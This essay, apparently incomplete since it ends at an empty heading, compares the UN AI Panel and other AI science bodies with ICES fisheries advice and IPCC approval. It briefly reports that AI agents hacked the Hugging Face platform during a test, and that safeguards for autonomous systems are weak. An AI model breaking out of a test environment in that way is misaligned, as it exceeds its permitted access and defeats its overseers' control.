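# Designing non-binding scientific panels on advanced AI

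## What a non-binding scientific panel is, and which ones exist for AI

A non-binding scientific panel is a group of experts who report to governments on a danger or a shared resource, and whose findings governments have no legal duty to follow. Northern European governments founded one such panel, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), in 1902, and it advises on how much fish fleets can take from the North Atlantic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, assesses climate research for governments. Artificial intelligence now has three such bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the United Nations (the UN AI Panel), the International AI Safety Report, and a scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act.

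In September 2026 the UN AI Panel published its first thematic brief, a short report on a single issue. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started. The Panel concluded that the traditional way of safeguarding such systems was "unravelling", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On the same day 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Most of the UN's 193 member states did not join them, and no state had any duty to act on the brief. The declaration is also poor evidence that the Panel influenced anyone, because diplomats must have settled most of its wording before the brief came out.

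### Assessment, advice and decision

An assessment summarizes what researchers know and how confident they are in it, without recommending what to do. Advice is a finding that answers a specific policy question, such as how many tonnes of fish fleets may catch next year, but governments make the decision.

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic went through all three stages in the autumn of 2025. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) put the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, at 2.74 million tonnes. That was below a limit of 3.07 million tonnes, the lowest level from which the stock has produced plenty of young. ICES then forecast how likely the stock was to be under the limit in 2027 for a range of possible catches in 2026.

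| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | What the figure stands for | Chance of being under the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES's advice | 50% |
| 299,010 | The limit that four governments chose | 57% |
| 755,143 | The estimated 2025 catch over again | 79% |

Everything up to this point is assessment. Advice also includes a judgement about acceptable risk. ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes because that catch gave the stock a 50% chance of being back above the limit in 2027. The biology of mackerel doesn't determine that 50% is the right probability. If ICES had required 60%, it would have had to advise almost no fishing, since even a complete stop gave only a 61% chance.

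On 15 December, delegations from the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom "noted" the advice and agreed on 299,010 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). That was 71% more than ICES had advised, but the figure came from another row of ICES's own table. ICES calculates it by taking the fishing rate that gives the largest sustainable catch from a healthy stock and lowering it in proportion to the stock's decline. The four governments therefore accepted the assessment without following the advice. EU ministers, who had the same document, set provisional limits for the first half of the year in line with the advice, at 90% of the advised level, EUbusiness reported.

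A year later all the parties, including the EU and Greenland, agreed on a catch limit of about 352,900 tonnes for 2027, which matched ICES's new advice, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, a report in the Russian trade press. The agreement doesn't necessarily show that they had become more willing to follow scientific advice, because following it in 2026 meant raising the limit by 18%. The advice had risen by 102%, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*.

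The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also found that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Panel gave this assessment without adding advice. Advice would have to answer a question such as "under what conditions may a company release a system that works for days without supervision?", and the Panel's mandate rules out prescribing an answer.

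Advice on AI would be hard to write even with a different mandate. Fisheries scientists have a unit (tonnes), a limit for the stock, and a yearly negotiation in which ministers have to settle on a figure. AI has no agreed equivalent of any of these, which makes it much harder to hold governments accountable. Anyone can calculate that four governments went 71% over the mackerel advice, but nobody can say how far a government that does nothing about the July warning has fallen short, because the warning gives no number to measure against.

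### Why governments create panels that they can ignore

States agree to have such panels in large part because they remain free to reject their advice. A government with a big fishing fleet or AI industry would hardly let a committee of scientists control it, but it can still use a common set of facts. For example, mackerel swim through several countries' waters, and if each government relied on its own count of the fish, they would have to argue about the size of the stock whenever they argued about how to share it.

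The December agreement shows that governments value the shared scientific assessment even when they override the advice. The four parties promised to keep contributing to the surveys behind ICES's estimates. They also asked ICES to test a long-term rule for setting catch limits and to simulate the effects of catches 10, 20 and 30% above the advice year after year.

For AI, the shared picture matters for a different reason, which is that knowledge is so unevenly spread. The UN AI Panel found in July that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel stresses that all member states get its assessments at the same time, whatever their level of technological development. This gives countries without leading AI companies information they could not produce alone, while countries that have such companies are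 assured that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Both groups could accept these terms, and the General Assembly created the Panel by consensus. A panel with binding powers, or one that covered military AI, would probably have met more opposition.

A non-binding panel can let governments appear to act while they wait for the next report. Members of the UN AI Panel pointed out in July that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Governments can also depart freely from the advice, as they have in fisheries. With no agreement on shares, each government set its own mackerel quota, and since 2010 catches have exceeded the advice by 39% on average, according to ICES. Without such a panel, though, each government would have relied on its own experts or on what companies chose to tell it, because a panel that governments had to obey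 was never on offer.

### Two kinds of stake

When people say that a panel has "members with strong stakes", they may mean member governments (the states that belong to the organisation the panel reports to) or panel members (the individual experts).

Governments have a stake in a panel's findings because they can lose money or power as a result. The four governments that set the 299,010-tonne mackerel limit answer to fleets that took 71% of the 2024 catch, and following the scientific advice would have cut the total to less than a quarter of the 2025 figure. Computing power for AI is even more concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known clusters and China has 15%, according to the Panel's figures in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. If a finding led to limits on training the most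 capable models, those two countries would be affected most. A country with no leading AI company might instead welcome an alarming report that slowed down the countries ahead of it.

Experts can have a personal stake in a panel's findings through a salary, a research grant, their reputation, or loyalty to a country. One member of the UN AI Panel, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and has a reason to exist only if AI is dangerous. Their opinions can't safely be inferred from their jobs. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* describes an event on 21 September 2026 at which Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and Bengio asked for a rational discussion in place of shouting. But anyone who dislikes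 a finding can still point to an expert's employer to discredit it. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, has already alleged close links between the Panel and donors who financed the companies it assesses.

Governments' and experts' interests can affect a scientific panel's report at different stages, so a safeguard against one does little against the other. Experts shape the text as they write it. Governments can weaken it if they have to approve it, and they can disregard it afterwards. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the UN AI Panel's findings, so governments cannot bargain over the wording. This does not stop a panel member from slanting a paragraph in favour of an employer or a cause. To guard against that, the UN relies mainly on requiring members to disclose their interests.

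### Credibility, relevance and fairness

Researchers who study scientific advice often start from a framework that David Cash, William Clark and colleagues set out in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). They argued that scientific information influences decisions when the people concerned see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound, salient if it is relevant to a choice decision-makers face and reaches them in time, and legitimate if those with something to lose believe the process was unbiased and took their values and interests seriously. Because all three depend on the audience's perception, a ministry in Beijing and a company in California can reach opposite verdicts on the same panel.

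Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one quality usually lowered the others. Timing shows this most clearly. The UN AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, just before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. This timing made the report more relevant but somewhat less credible, because four months is very little time for 40 people to cover subjects from child safety to the labour market. The Panel called the report preliminary and promised a fuller one for May 2027.

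Choosing a panel's members involves a trade-off between credibility and fairness. If technical skill with the most advanced models were the only test, people from a handful of American and Chinese institutions would hold a large share of the seats, and many governments would see the report as someone else's. Reserving seats for every region helps with that but leaves fewer for specialists. A company executive brings knowledge of how the companies work, but people who distrust the companies would trust the panel somewhat less. Giving precise advice also involves a trade-off. A catch figure such as 174,357 tonnes is very useful to a minister, but it depends on someone's choice of acceptable risk, and a fleet that loses by it can call that choice biased.

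This trade-off has exceptions. Current AI models train on only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, and errors in machine translation can affect diagnoses and treatment. Experts who work in the remaining languages know of AI failures that a researcher in San Francisco may never come across, so including them makes a panel both fairer and better informed.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a similar tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence. He argues that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance these needs.

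### The three AI panels

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with thematic briefs whenever the Panel thinks them necessary. The Panel is meant to synthesise existing research, and its scope excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity.

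The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, may also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not require governments to reply. The Assembly can reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue at a review in 2027, when the Panel may have published only two annual reports. Because governments will soon decide the Panel's future, its experts have some reason not to annoy them, even though no government edits their text.

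The **International AI Safety Report** grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and which techniques reduce those risks, which is a narrower subject than the UN AI Panel's. Independent experts write it, and an advisory group nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations comments on the drafts. Like the UN AI Panel, it makes no policy recommendations. Because Bengio leads both efforts, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

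**The EU's scientific panel.** The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, instructs the European Commission to set up a panel of independent experts. The Commission's detailed rules, issued in March 2025, allow up to 60 members. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, on how to evaluate those models and which ones pose risks serious enough to bring extra legal duties. It can also send the Office a formal "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission is free to disagree with the panel, but if it agrees, it can use its legal powers to act, including by fining the companies concerned. Neither of the other two bodies is backed by such powers.

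## How fisheries separate scientific advice from quota decisions

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) has more experience than any AI panel in giving governments an exact figure and leaving the decision to them. It advises on around 200 fish stocks a year, and *Making Science Relevant* (Sundqvist and Linke, 2024) traces the fixed route each figure takes from scientists to officials to ministers. The mackerel advice for 2026 shows who controls each step, partly because ICES's own scientists disagreed during the process.

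### From a paid request to a published figure

ICES writes its advice for paying clients, which are the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and two international fisheries bodies. The European Commission, the most important client, signs a formal agreement that covers both the advice and the payment. Clients can change the goal of the advice, but they don't write it. ICES aims for the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can support year after year, "unless otherwise requested", according to its *Advice on fishing opportunities (2023)* (2024).

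Every few years ICES re-examines the method it uses to assess a stock, in a review called a benchmark. The mackerel benchmark took place at the end of March 2025. Two outside scientists reviewed the report, an oversight group checked it, and ICES's Advisory Committee approved it, according to the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), through which fishing companies and other interested groups advise the Commission. In August and September an expert group added the latest data, estimated the size of the stock and forecast the effect of different catches. A drafting group then turned the results into a recommendation, which the Advisory Committee approved and ICES published on 30 September.

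| Step | Who does the work | How governments are involved |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The client and ICES | They choose the question and pay |
| Benchmark | ICES scientists and outside reviewers | They may send observers |
| Stock assessment | An expert group | National delegates nominate its members |
| Drafting | A drafting group | Delegates or Advisory Committee members nominate its members |
| Approval | The Advisory Committee | Each government appoints scientists to it |
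| Proposal | The European Commission | Officials may depart from the advice |
| Decision | Ministers | They may depart from the advice and the proposal |

According to ICES's *How we work*, the peer reviewers must have no direct stake in the matter, and officials from public authorities may observe every step up to approval. Attendance at the final meetings is limited to committee members or their alternates, and other ICES experts as observers, according to ICES's *How to join the advisory process*. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the text does not need government approval.

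Governments still have some influence because they choose the scientists and decide how much time their national institutes spend on each stock. The Pelagic Advisory Council complains that a stock can get too little attention if it matters little to the institute responsible for it. The council wants several assessors for each stock, ideally from different institutes. That would also make it harder for one country to influence a result.

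Fishing companies have no seat of their own in the groups that write the advice. The Pelagic Advisory Council meets the Commission before and after the Commission's meetings with ICES, and it has asked to help draft special requests and, later, the requests for yearly advice. There's a reasonable case for letting it help with special requests, since people who fish may know which questions matter. But a group that helps frame the question can rule out unwelcome answers without changing the science.

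### From a stock estimate to a number of tonnes

ICES expresses fishing pressure as a rate, F. At a rate of 0.20, boats remove about 18% of the fish in a year, if nothing else kills any. For each well-studied stock, scientists estimate F(MSY), the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and a trigger, a level of spawning stock below which fishing should ease off. While the spawning-stock biomass (SSB) is at or above the trigger, ICES advises fishing at F(MSY). Below it, ICES cuts the rate in proportion:

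F = F(MSY) × SSB / trigger

Suppose that the usual fishing rate, F(MSY), is 0.20, the trigger is a spawning stock of 4 million tonnes, and scientists estimate the stock at 3 million tonnes. The stock is at three quarters of the trigger, so the rate falls to three quarters of its usual value, 0.15. Boats then take about 14% of the fish instead of 18%, from a smaller stock. In a simplified calculation that counts only spawning fish and ignores natural deaths, the catch falls from about 725,000 tonnes to about 418,000, so a 25% smaller stock means a 42% smaller catch. This is why advice swings so much more than the stocks, which is hard on fleets that have boats to pay for.

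For mackerel, F(MSY) is 0.191 and the trigger is 4.12 million tonnes. ICES set the trigger about a third above the 3.07-million-tonne limit to allow for error, so that when the estimate is exactly at the trigger, there is only about a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit. In 2025 the estimate was 2.74 million tonnes, so the formula gave a rate of 0.191 × 2.74/4.12 = 0.127, which corresponds to a catch of 299,010 tonnes. The four governments later adopted that figure.

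ICES didn't advise that figure, because the stock was below the limit as well as the trigger. For such stocks, the ICES (2024) technical guidelines also require the advised catch to leave a better than even chance of the stock being above the limit in the year after the advice applies. If no catch meets this condition, ICES advises zero. For mackerel, this meant cutting the rate again, to 0.072, and the catch to 174,357 tonnes.

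### A disagreement worth 125,000 tonnes

Whether a stock will recover by 2027 depends heavily on young fish that nobody has counted yet. ICES estimates their numbers from those of past years, so the forecast depends on which years it uses.

The scientists at the benchmark had found that mackerel became less productive around 2014, and therefore used the years from 2014 onwards. The first three of those years were better than the ones that followed, so starting from 2017 gives a more pessimistic forecast. The expert group tried both, found no scientific reason to depart from the benchmark, and recommended 2014. The drafting group chose 2017 after talking to the expert group's chair. It reasoned that the uncounted young fish would make up a large part of the 2027 spawning stock (more than 40%, according to ICES), and that new guidelines called for an assumption that reflected the currently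 low productivity. The Advisory Committee approved the change.

According to the Pelagic Advisory Council, this one change cut the advice from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357. If so, the four governments set the limit that ICES's mackerel specialists would have supported. The governments may simply have preferred the larger number. Still, it is harder to say they overrode the science, because scientists at two stages of the same process had backed different answers.

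The Pelagic Advisory Council objected that a drafting group had settled a scientific question against the specialists' recommendation and that the process was opaque, though it said it had no issue with the final figure. The Advisory Committee had approved the new guidelines in early March, but its report on that meeting was still unpublished when the expert group met in August.

The objection about secrecy is stronger than the one about who decided. How pessimistic to be about a badly depleted stock is partly a judgement about risk, and a drafting group that deals with many stocks is well placed to make that judgement consistently. But ICES should have chosen between the two versions at the benchmark. By September the expert group had run both, so the people choosing could know what each would mean for the advice. Any panel, including one on AI, can have this problem if it leaves its choice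 of baseline open until the results are in.

A year later, ICES estimated that the stock was back above the limit, even though boats were on course to catch more than twice the advised amount in 2026. That doesn't prove the drafting group wrong, because ICES's 2025 figures gave the stock a better than one-in-three chance of being above the limit in 2027 even with a catch of about 400,000 tonnes. Scientists also revise their estimates of past stocks. In a FiskerForum article about an earlier revision of the mackerel model, the researchers Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug similarly argued that advice has to rest on what scientists know at the time, and that later knowledge will change the model again.

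### The "TAC machine"

ICES's scientists give their advice in tonnes because ministers set the yearly limit, called the total allowable catch (TAC), in tonnes. The researchers Petter Holm and Kåre Nielsen coined the term "TAC machine" for the way the science and the politics fit together, and Sundqvist and Linke use it to explain how the system came about.

In the 1950s and 1960s, fisheries scientists developed a method for reconstructing a fish stock from the ages of the fish caught and an estimate of how many had died naturally. This let them forecast the next year's stock and calculate how many tonnes boats could take. Over the same period, the international fisheries commissions were considering whether to limit catches or fishing effort, such as days at sea. They chose catch limits mainly because these were easier to divide among countries and to administer, not because anyone had shown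 they were best for the fish. The first limit, in 1970, covered haddock on Georges Bank, off the north-eastern United States. By 1977 catch limits covered 70 stocks in the North Atlantic, and the EU built its fisheries policy on them in 1983.

Once scientists and ministers used the same unit, they could divide the work, with ICES calculating a recommended catch limit and ministers choosing the actual one. Within the EU, a rule called relative stability removes much of the remaining conflict by giving each country a fixed percentage of each limit, based on its historic catches. The yearly argument is therefore mostly about the total.

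The Commission receives the advice, consults other bodies, including its own scientific committee, and proposes limits to the ministers. Its proposals can be stricter than the usual rule. In November 2026 it proposed a 15% cut for sole in the Bay of Biscay, rather than the 9% cut that fishing at the MSY rate would have meant, because scientists had warned that the stock might not recover even at that rate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*. Ministers are due to decide on 14 and 15 December. A Commission insider quoted by Sundqvist and Linke described such meetings as "horse-trading" in which ministers often ignored the Commission's red lines.

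Sundqvist and Linke also think that the neat division hides the political aim behind the advice. ICES presents its work as facts for others to act on, but the whole calculation is meant to let people catch as many fish as possible without harming the stock's ability to reproduce. Some environmental organisations want a different aim. In CCB's *Joint NGO recommendations on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities for 2026*, a group of them asked for limits "well below" the MSY rate so that stocks would recover quickly. ICES could calculate a figure for that goal too, if a client asked. The separation still lets outsiders see which part of a catch limit came from the scientists and which part ministers added, even though it doesn't make the advice neutral.

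### How often governments exceed the advice

The UK publishes an unusually detailed yearly check on the catch limits it negotiates. *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (Gilmour and Bell, 2026) compared 79 limits for 2026 with ICES's advice. Gilmour and Bell work for Cefas, the government's marine science agency, and wrote the report for the ministry responsible for fisheries. Of the 79 limits, 31 passed, 46 (58%) failed and two could not be scored. The 58% is not necessarily the share of limits that governments set above the advice.

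Gilmour and Bell applied two tests. Twenty-six catch limits, a third of the total, failed the first because they were higher than the advice. Another 20 were within the advice but failed the second test, which covers limits whose areas don't match the stocks that ICES assesses. Most of these failed because total catches had exceeded the advice in at least two of the last three years with data. For blue whiting and one herring stock, governments had agreed a total in line with the advice, but then declared national quotas that added up to more.

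The count gives every limit the same weight, whatever its size. The limit for small-eyed ray in the Bristol Channel and nearby waters counts as one failure because a new clause let boats take 5.15 tonnes of it in the eastern English Channel. So does the mackerel limit, which was nearly 125,000 tonnes above the advice. The EU's scientific committee on fisheries has warned about the same problem in its own averages (quoted in Pelagic Advisory Council, 2025). In a total measured in tonnes, a few huge stocks like mackerel would obscure the results for all the others.

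Quota areas and fish stocks rarely match. A single limit for Norway lobster covers eight separate stocks, so boats can overfish one of them while staying within the total. Gilmour and Bell call the comparison between catch limits and scientific advice "highly complex and potentially open to interpretation". But they apply the same method to the same 79 limits each year, which makes the trend more reliable than any single year's count. The number of limits that passed rose from 26 in 2021 to 36 in 2024, stayed there in 2025 and fell to 31 in 2026.

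Limits for the best-studied stocks passed much more often. Of the 59 with MSY advice, 28 passed, compared with three of the 20 with precautionary advice, which ICES gives when it has too little data for the MSY method. Ministers may take precise estimates more seriously, but the stocks with little data may also tend to be neglected ones that boats catch by accident.

For 2026, EU ministers set 81% of the limits for stocks that the EU manages alone, in the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark and Sweden, in line with MSY advice, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025). On the first of the two British tests, 65% of the UK's limits were within the advice. Much of the gap may come from the need to negotiate, because the UK figure covers only limits that the country had to agree with others.

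Ministers sometimes set quotas below the scientific advice. In October 2026 they raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71%, still less than ICES had recommended, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*.

### Why ministers go above the advice

Governments most often set catch limits above scientific advice because boats can't choose exactly which fish they catch. A trawler after haddock will also bring up cod, so a zero limit for cod could close the haddock fishery as well. The UK's fisheries minister told Parliament that the UK and EU had set limits above ICES's headline advice for 18 stocks (Eagle, 2025). She explained that these included limits for "severely depleted stocks in mixed fisheries", which cover only accidental catches.

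Three groups of cod mix in the North Sea, and boats often catch them together. The southern group is so depleted that ICES thought any catch would push it below safe levels. ICES couldn't measure how far the groups overlap, so it advised no catch of any of them for 2026, according to Fry Magazine's *ICES recommends zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026*. Scottish fishing organisations criticised the advice.

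The UK, the EU and Norway set a limit above zero anyway. Eagle cited the "social and economic importance of cod in the mixed fishery". She added that ICES projected a rise in cod biomass at that limit, and that the three parties had agreed further seasonal closures and new restrictions on targeting cod in the southern North Sea. This is a reasonable answer because it addresses the danger ICES had identified. But Eagle didn't say which of the three groups would grow, and cod as a whole could grow while the southern group kept shrinking.

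ICES deliberately leaves it to ministers to weigh protecting a stock against keeping boats working. Where boats catch several stocks of one species together, its guidelines still require separate advice for each stock, with a note about the mixture. It publishes its mixed-fisheries calculations separately, according to its *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022*. Scientists can then tell ministers how a cod limit would affect the cod, and ministers have to justify how much weight they give to keeping the haddock boats working.

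Campaigners answer that ministers use jobs as an excuse every year and the jobs depend on the fish in the end. "Short-term economic gain can no longer justify ignoring scientific advice", Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation said in The Independent's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse*. The mixed-fisheries argument is also weak for mackerel, because boats mostly catch it in large shoals with nets set for mackerel.

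Some fishermen reject the advice itself. In late November 2026, ICES advised a 2027 catch of 552 tonnes of cod on the Faroe Plateau, down 91% from the previous advice. Boats were on course to land nearly 11,000 tonnes in 2026. Critics in Local.fo's *Extreme cod quota proposal sparks debate over fisheries advice* object that ICES and the national institute have a monopoly on advice, with no independent check. They also say that politicians largely ignored earlier calls for drastic cuts and that the cod recovered within a year or two.

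That kind of recovery is weaker evidence than it seems. ICES gave the stock a 50% chance of being above its limit by 2028 with the advised catch, and only 55% with no fishing. With odds like these, some stocks will recover despite grim advice, and others will not recover even without fishing. The complaint about a monopoly is stronger. Outside reviewers examine ICES's methods, but ICES runs the review, and its own Advisory Committee makes the final decision on the result.

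### Mackerel: agreement on the science and not on the shares

The countries that fish mackerel mainly dispute how much each may catch. Their agreed limit for 2004 was 532,000 tonnes, slightly below ICES's advice, but boats caught about 661,000. Then the fish began to appear in new places. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008, according to ICES's records. The Faroese catch rose from about 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011, and Greenland's rose from almost nothing in 2011 to nearly 79,000 tonnes in 2014.

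Fixed shares work inside the EU because its members accept historic catches as the basis. Iceland would have had almost no mackerel on that basis, but it could claim a large share based on where the fish now swim. No scientific finding can decide between the two principles. For every year since 2010, the "limit" in ICES's table is the sum of the quotas that governments declared for themselves. In 2018 these came to 998,000 tonnes, compared with an advised catch of 551,000.

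A country that cuts its own quota in this situation mostly leaves more fish for the others, so each has a reason to hold out for a large share even if it fully accepts the assessment. According to Fishnews, the North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which speaks for 58 companies, says that unilateral quotas push the total above the advice even when governments have agreed on a limit. The British mackerel industry also wants a wider agreement, according to *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), and so do supermarkets, according to *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026).

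Russia gave itself a 2026 mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total catch limit, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*. That percentage implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, which is the limit the four governments set rather than the lower figure ICES advised. Russia's quota was 39% of the ICES figure. By exceeding the advice, the four governments had also raised the base from which others could calculate their claims.

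Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reprinted a statement in which the Commission said Russia's share was almost five times what it had been in 2004. That is a fair complaint about shares, but Russia's quota in tonnes was smaller than the 84,526 tonnes its boats caught in 2024.

In June 2026 the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in international waters, limited Russia's mackerel catch there to 1,495 tonnes. They agreed not to refuel Russian vessels that exceeded the limit or accept fish from them at sea, and the EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to such vessels carrying mackerel. The measures took effect in August over Russia's objection. The limit is 0.5% of the four governments' total, so it too is based on the higher figure.

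At the end of September, ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported this as a rise of 102%. A day later, *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported it as a fall of 11%. Both are right because they compare the advice with different figures.

| Starting figure | Tonnes | Change to 352,938 |
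|---|---|---|
| ICES's advice for 2026 | 174,357 | up 102% |
| The four governments' limit for 2026 | 299,010 | up 18% |
| Expected catch in 2026 | just under 400,000 | down 11% |
| Estimated catch in 2025 | 755,143 | down 53% |

The year before, ICES had printed two such comparisons side by side, when its mackerel advice for 2026 was 70% below its previous advice and 77% below the expected catch. The Independent used the 70% figure in its headline, and the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat* used the 77% figure. A minister can likewise choose the comparison that makes a quota decision look more generous or more strict.

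Much of the doubling probably comes from the advice rule rather than from growth in the stock. The stock is back above the limit, so the second condition no longer lowers the advised catch, and ICES can return to the plain formula. That formula alone would have given 299,010 tonnes for 2026, so under the same formula the advice rose by about 18%.

In November NEAFC's members adopted the 352,938 tonnes by majority, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. They allotted 1,765 tonnes, again 0.5% of the total, to Russia, which voted against the decision and faces sanctions if it takes more. The members also set totals for blue whiting and herring that matched ICES's advice, but they did not divide the herring among themselves and left each party to set its own blue whiting quota by 1 May. In 2026, the quotas governments set separately for those two stocks had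 added up to more than the agreed totals.

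## How governments approve climate summaries line by line

ICES publishes its advice without asking governments to agree to the wording, but the IPCC asks its member governments to agree to every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, the part of a report that most politicians will read. Governments also run the IPCC. All 195 members can send delegates to its plenary sessions, held once or twice a year, which decide what reports the scientists will write and when they will publish them.

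### From an outline to an approved summary

An IPCC assessment has three main reports, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt, and ways to limit warming (mitigation). A shorter synthesis report follows. Governments start by approving an outline of each main report. They approved the outlines for the current, seventh assessment at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. About 300 delegates from 124 countries attended, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (2025), and the meeting ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).

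Delegates work hard on an outline because it determines what the authors will cover. The next reports will, for the first time, have chapters on climate finance and on irreversible harm to particular countries. Developing countries care about both subjects, so a government can gain something before the writing starts.

Governments and other organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, its scientific leadership, picks the authors. It selects them for expertise in the topic and a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). The authors must also comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. They assess research that others have already published, working unpaid alongside their ordinary jobs. Governments have no part in this work until the review.

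The drafts go through three rounds of review, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental negotiations. Experts comment in the first round, experts and governments in the second, and governments alone in the third. Up to this point a government can only comment, and the authors decide what to change.

At the approval session, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with authors present. They don't vote, and a sentence stays only if no government holds out against it. The full Panel then adopts the summary. Governments accept the long underlying report as a whole, without negotiating its sentences. At the end of the cycle, the Panel also goes through the summary of the synthesis report line by line.

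Authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying report, so both they and the delegates can keep a sentence out of the summary, but neither group can force one in. This protects accuracy much better than completeness, because a government can keep out a true statement by objecting until the others give up.

### How approval changes the text

In a 2016 study in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found that the text usually grew during government review and approval. It shrank where a passage was politically sensitive and governments failed to agree. One would expect both results under the consensus rule. A delegate who dislikes a sentence will often settle for a qualification or an extra example, which makes the text longer. When no addition will satisfy everyone, delegates delete the passage.

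Growth in length is a poor measure of softening, though, because an added clause can blur a finding, make it more precise, or mention a region missing from the draft.

The best-known deletion happened in 2014, when governments meeting in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation removed the authors' figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. David Victor, who had helped to write the report, protested in *Science* with Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi. The figures survived in the longer documents behind the summary, but most ministers and journalists don't look there.

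Delegates in Berlin could want the figures removed without disputing the data. The UN climate treaty of 1992 puts heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries. A chart that sorts countries by present income groups them differently, and it draws attention to fast-growing economies that the treaty counts as developing. In a reply in the same journal, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha pointed out that the way data are presented has political implications of its own.

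The governments that objected had a point, because there is no neutral way to chart emissions by country group. A populous country that industrialised late looks like a huge emitter in a chart of this year's totals and a small one in a chart of emissions per person since 1850. Both charts can be correct, but that is a better reason to print both than to print neither. When governments can agree only on deletion, readers get less information than either side had. A summary with no figures by country group also suits some governments more than others.

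India still makes a similar complaint about the research itself. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents the country at the IPCC, told Reuters in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that the models used to project warming give too little weight to rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. He says the reports sometimes "simply ducked" questions of equity. A government that believes a report's framing already favours others will see approval as its one chance to correct the balance, while the report's authors will see its changes as interference.

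The IPCC's reports have become steadily more alarming since the first one in 1990, according to cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a Swiss wire report, even though governments approved the summaries. No one can know what the summaries would have contained without approval. The Berlin case suggests that the findings lost in approval are mostly those about particular countries or groups of countries, which bear most directly on who should act.

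### What approval buys

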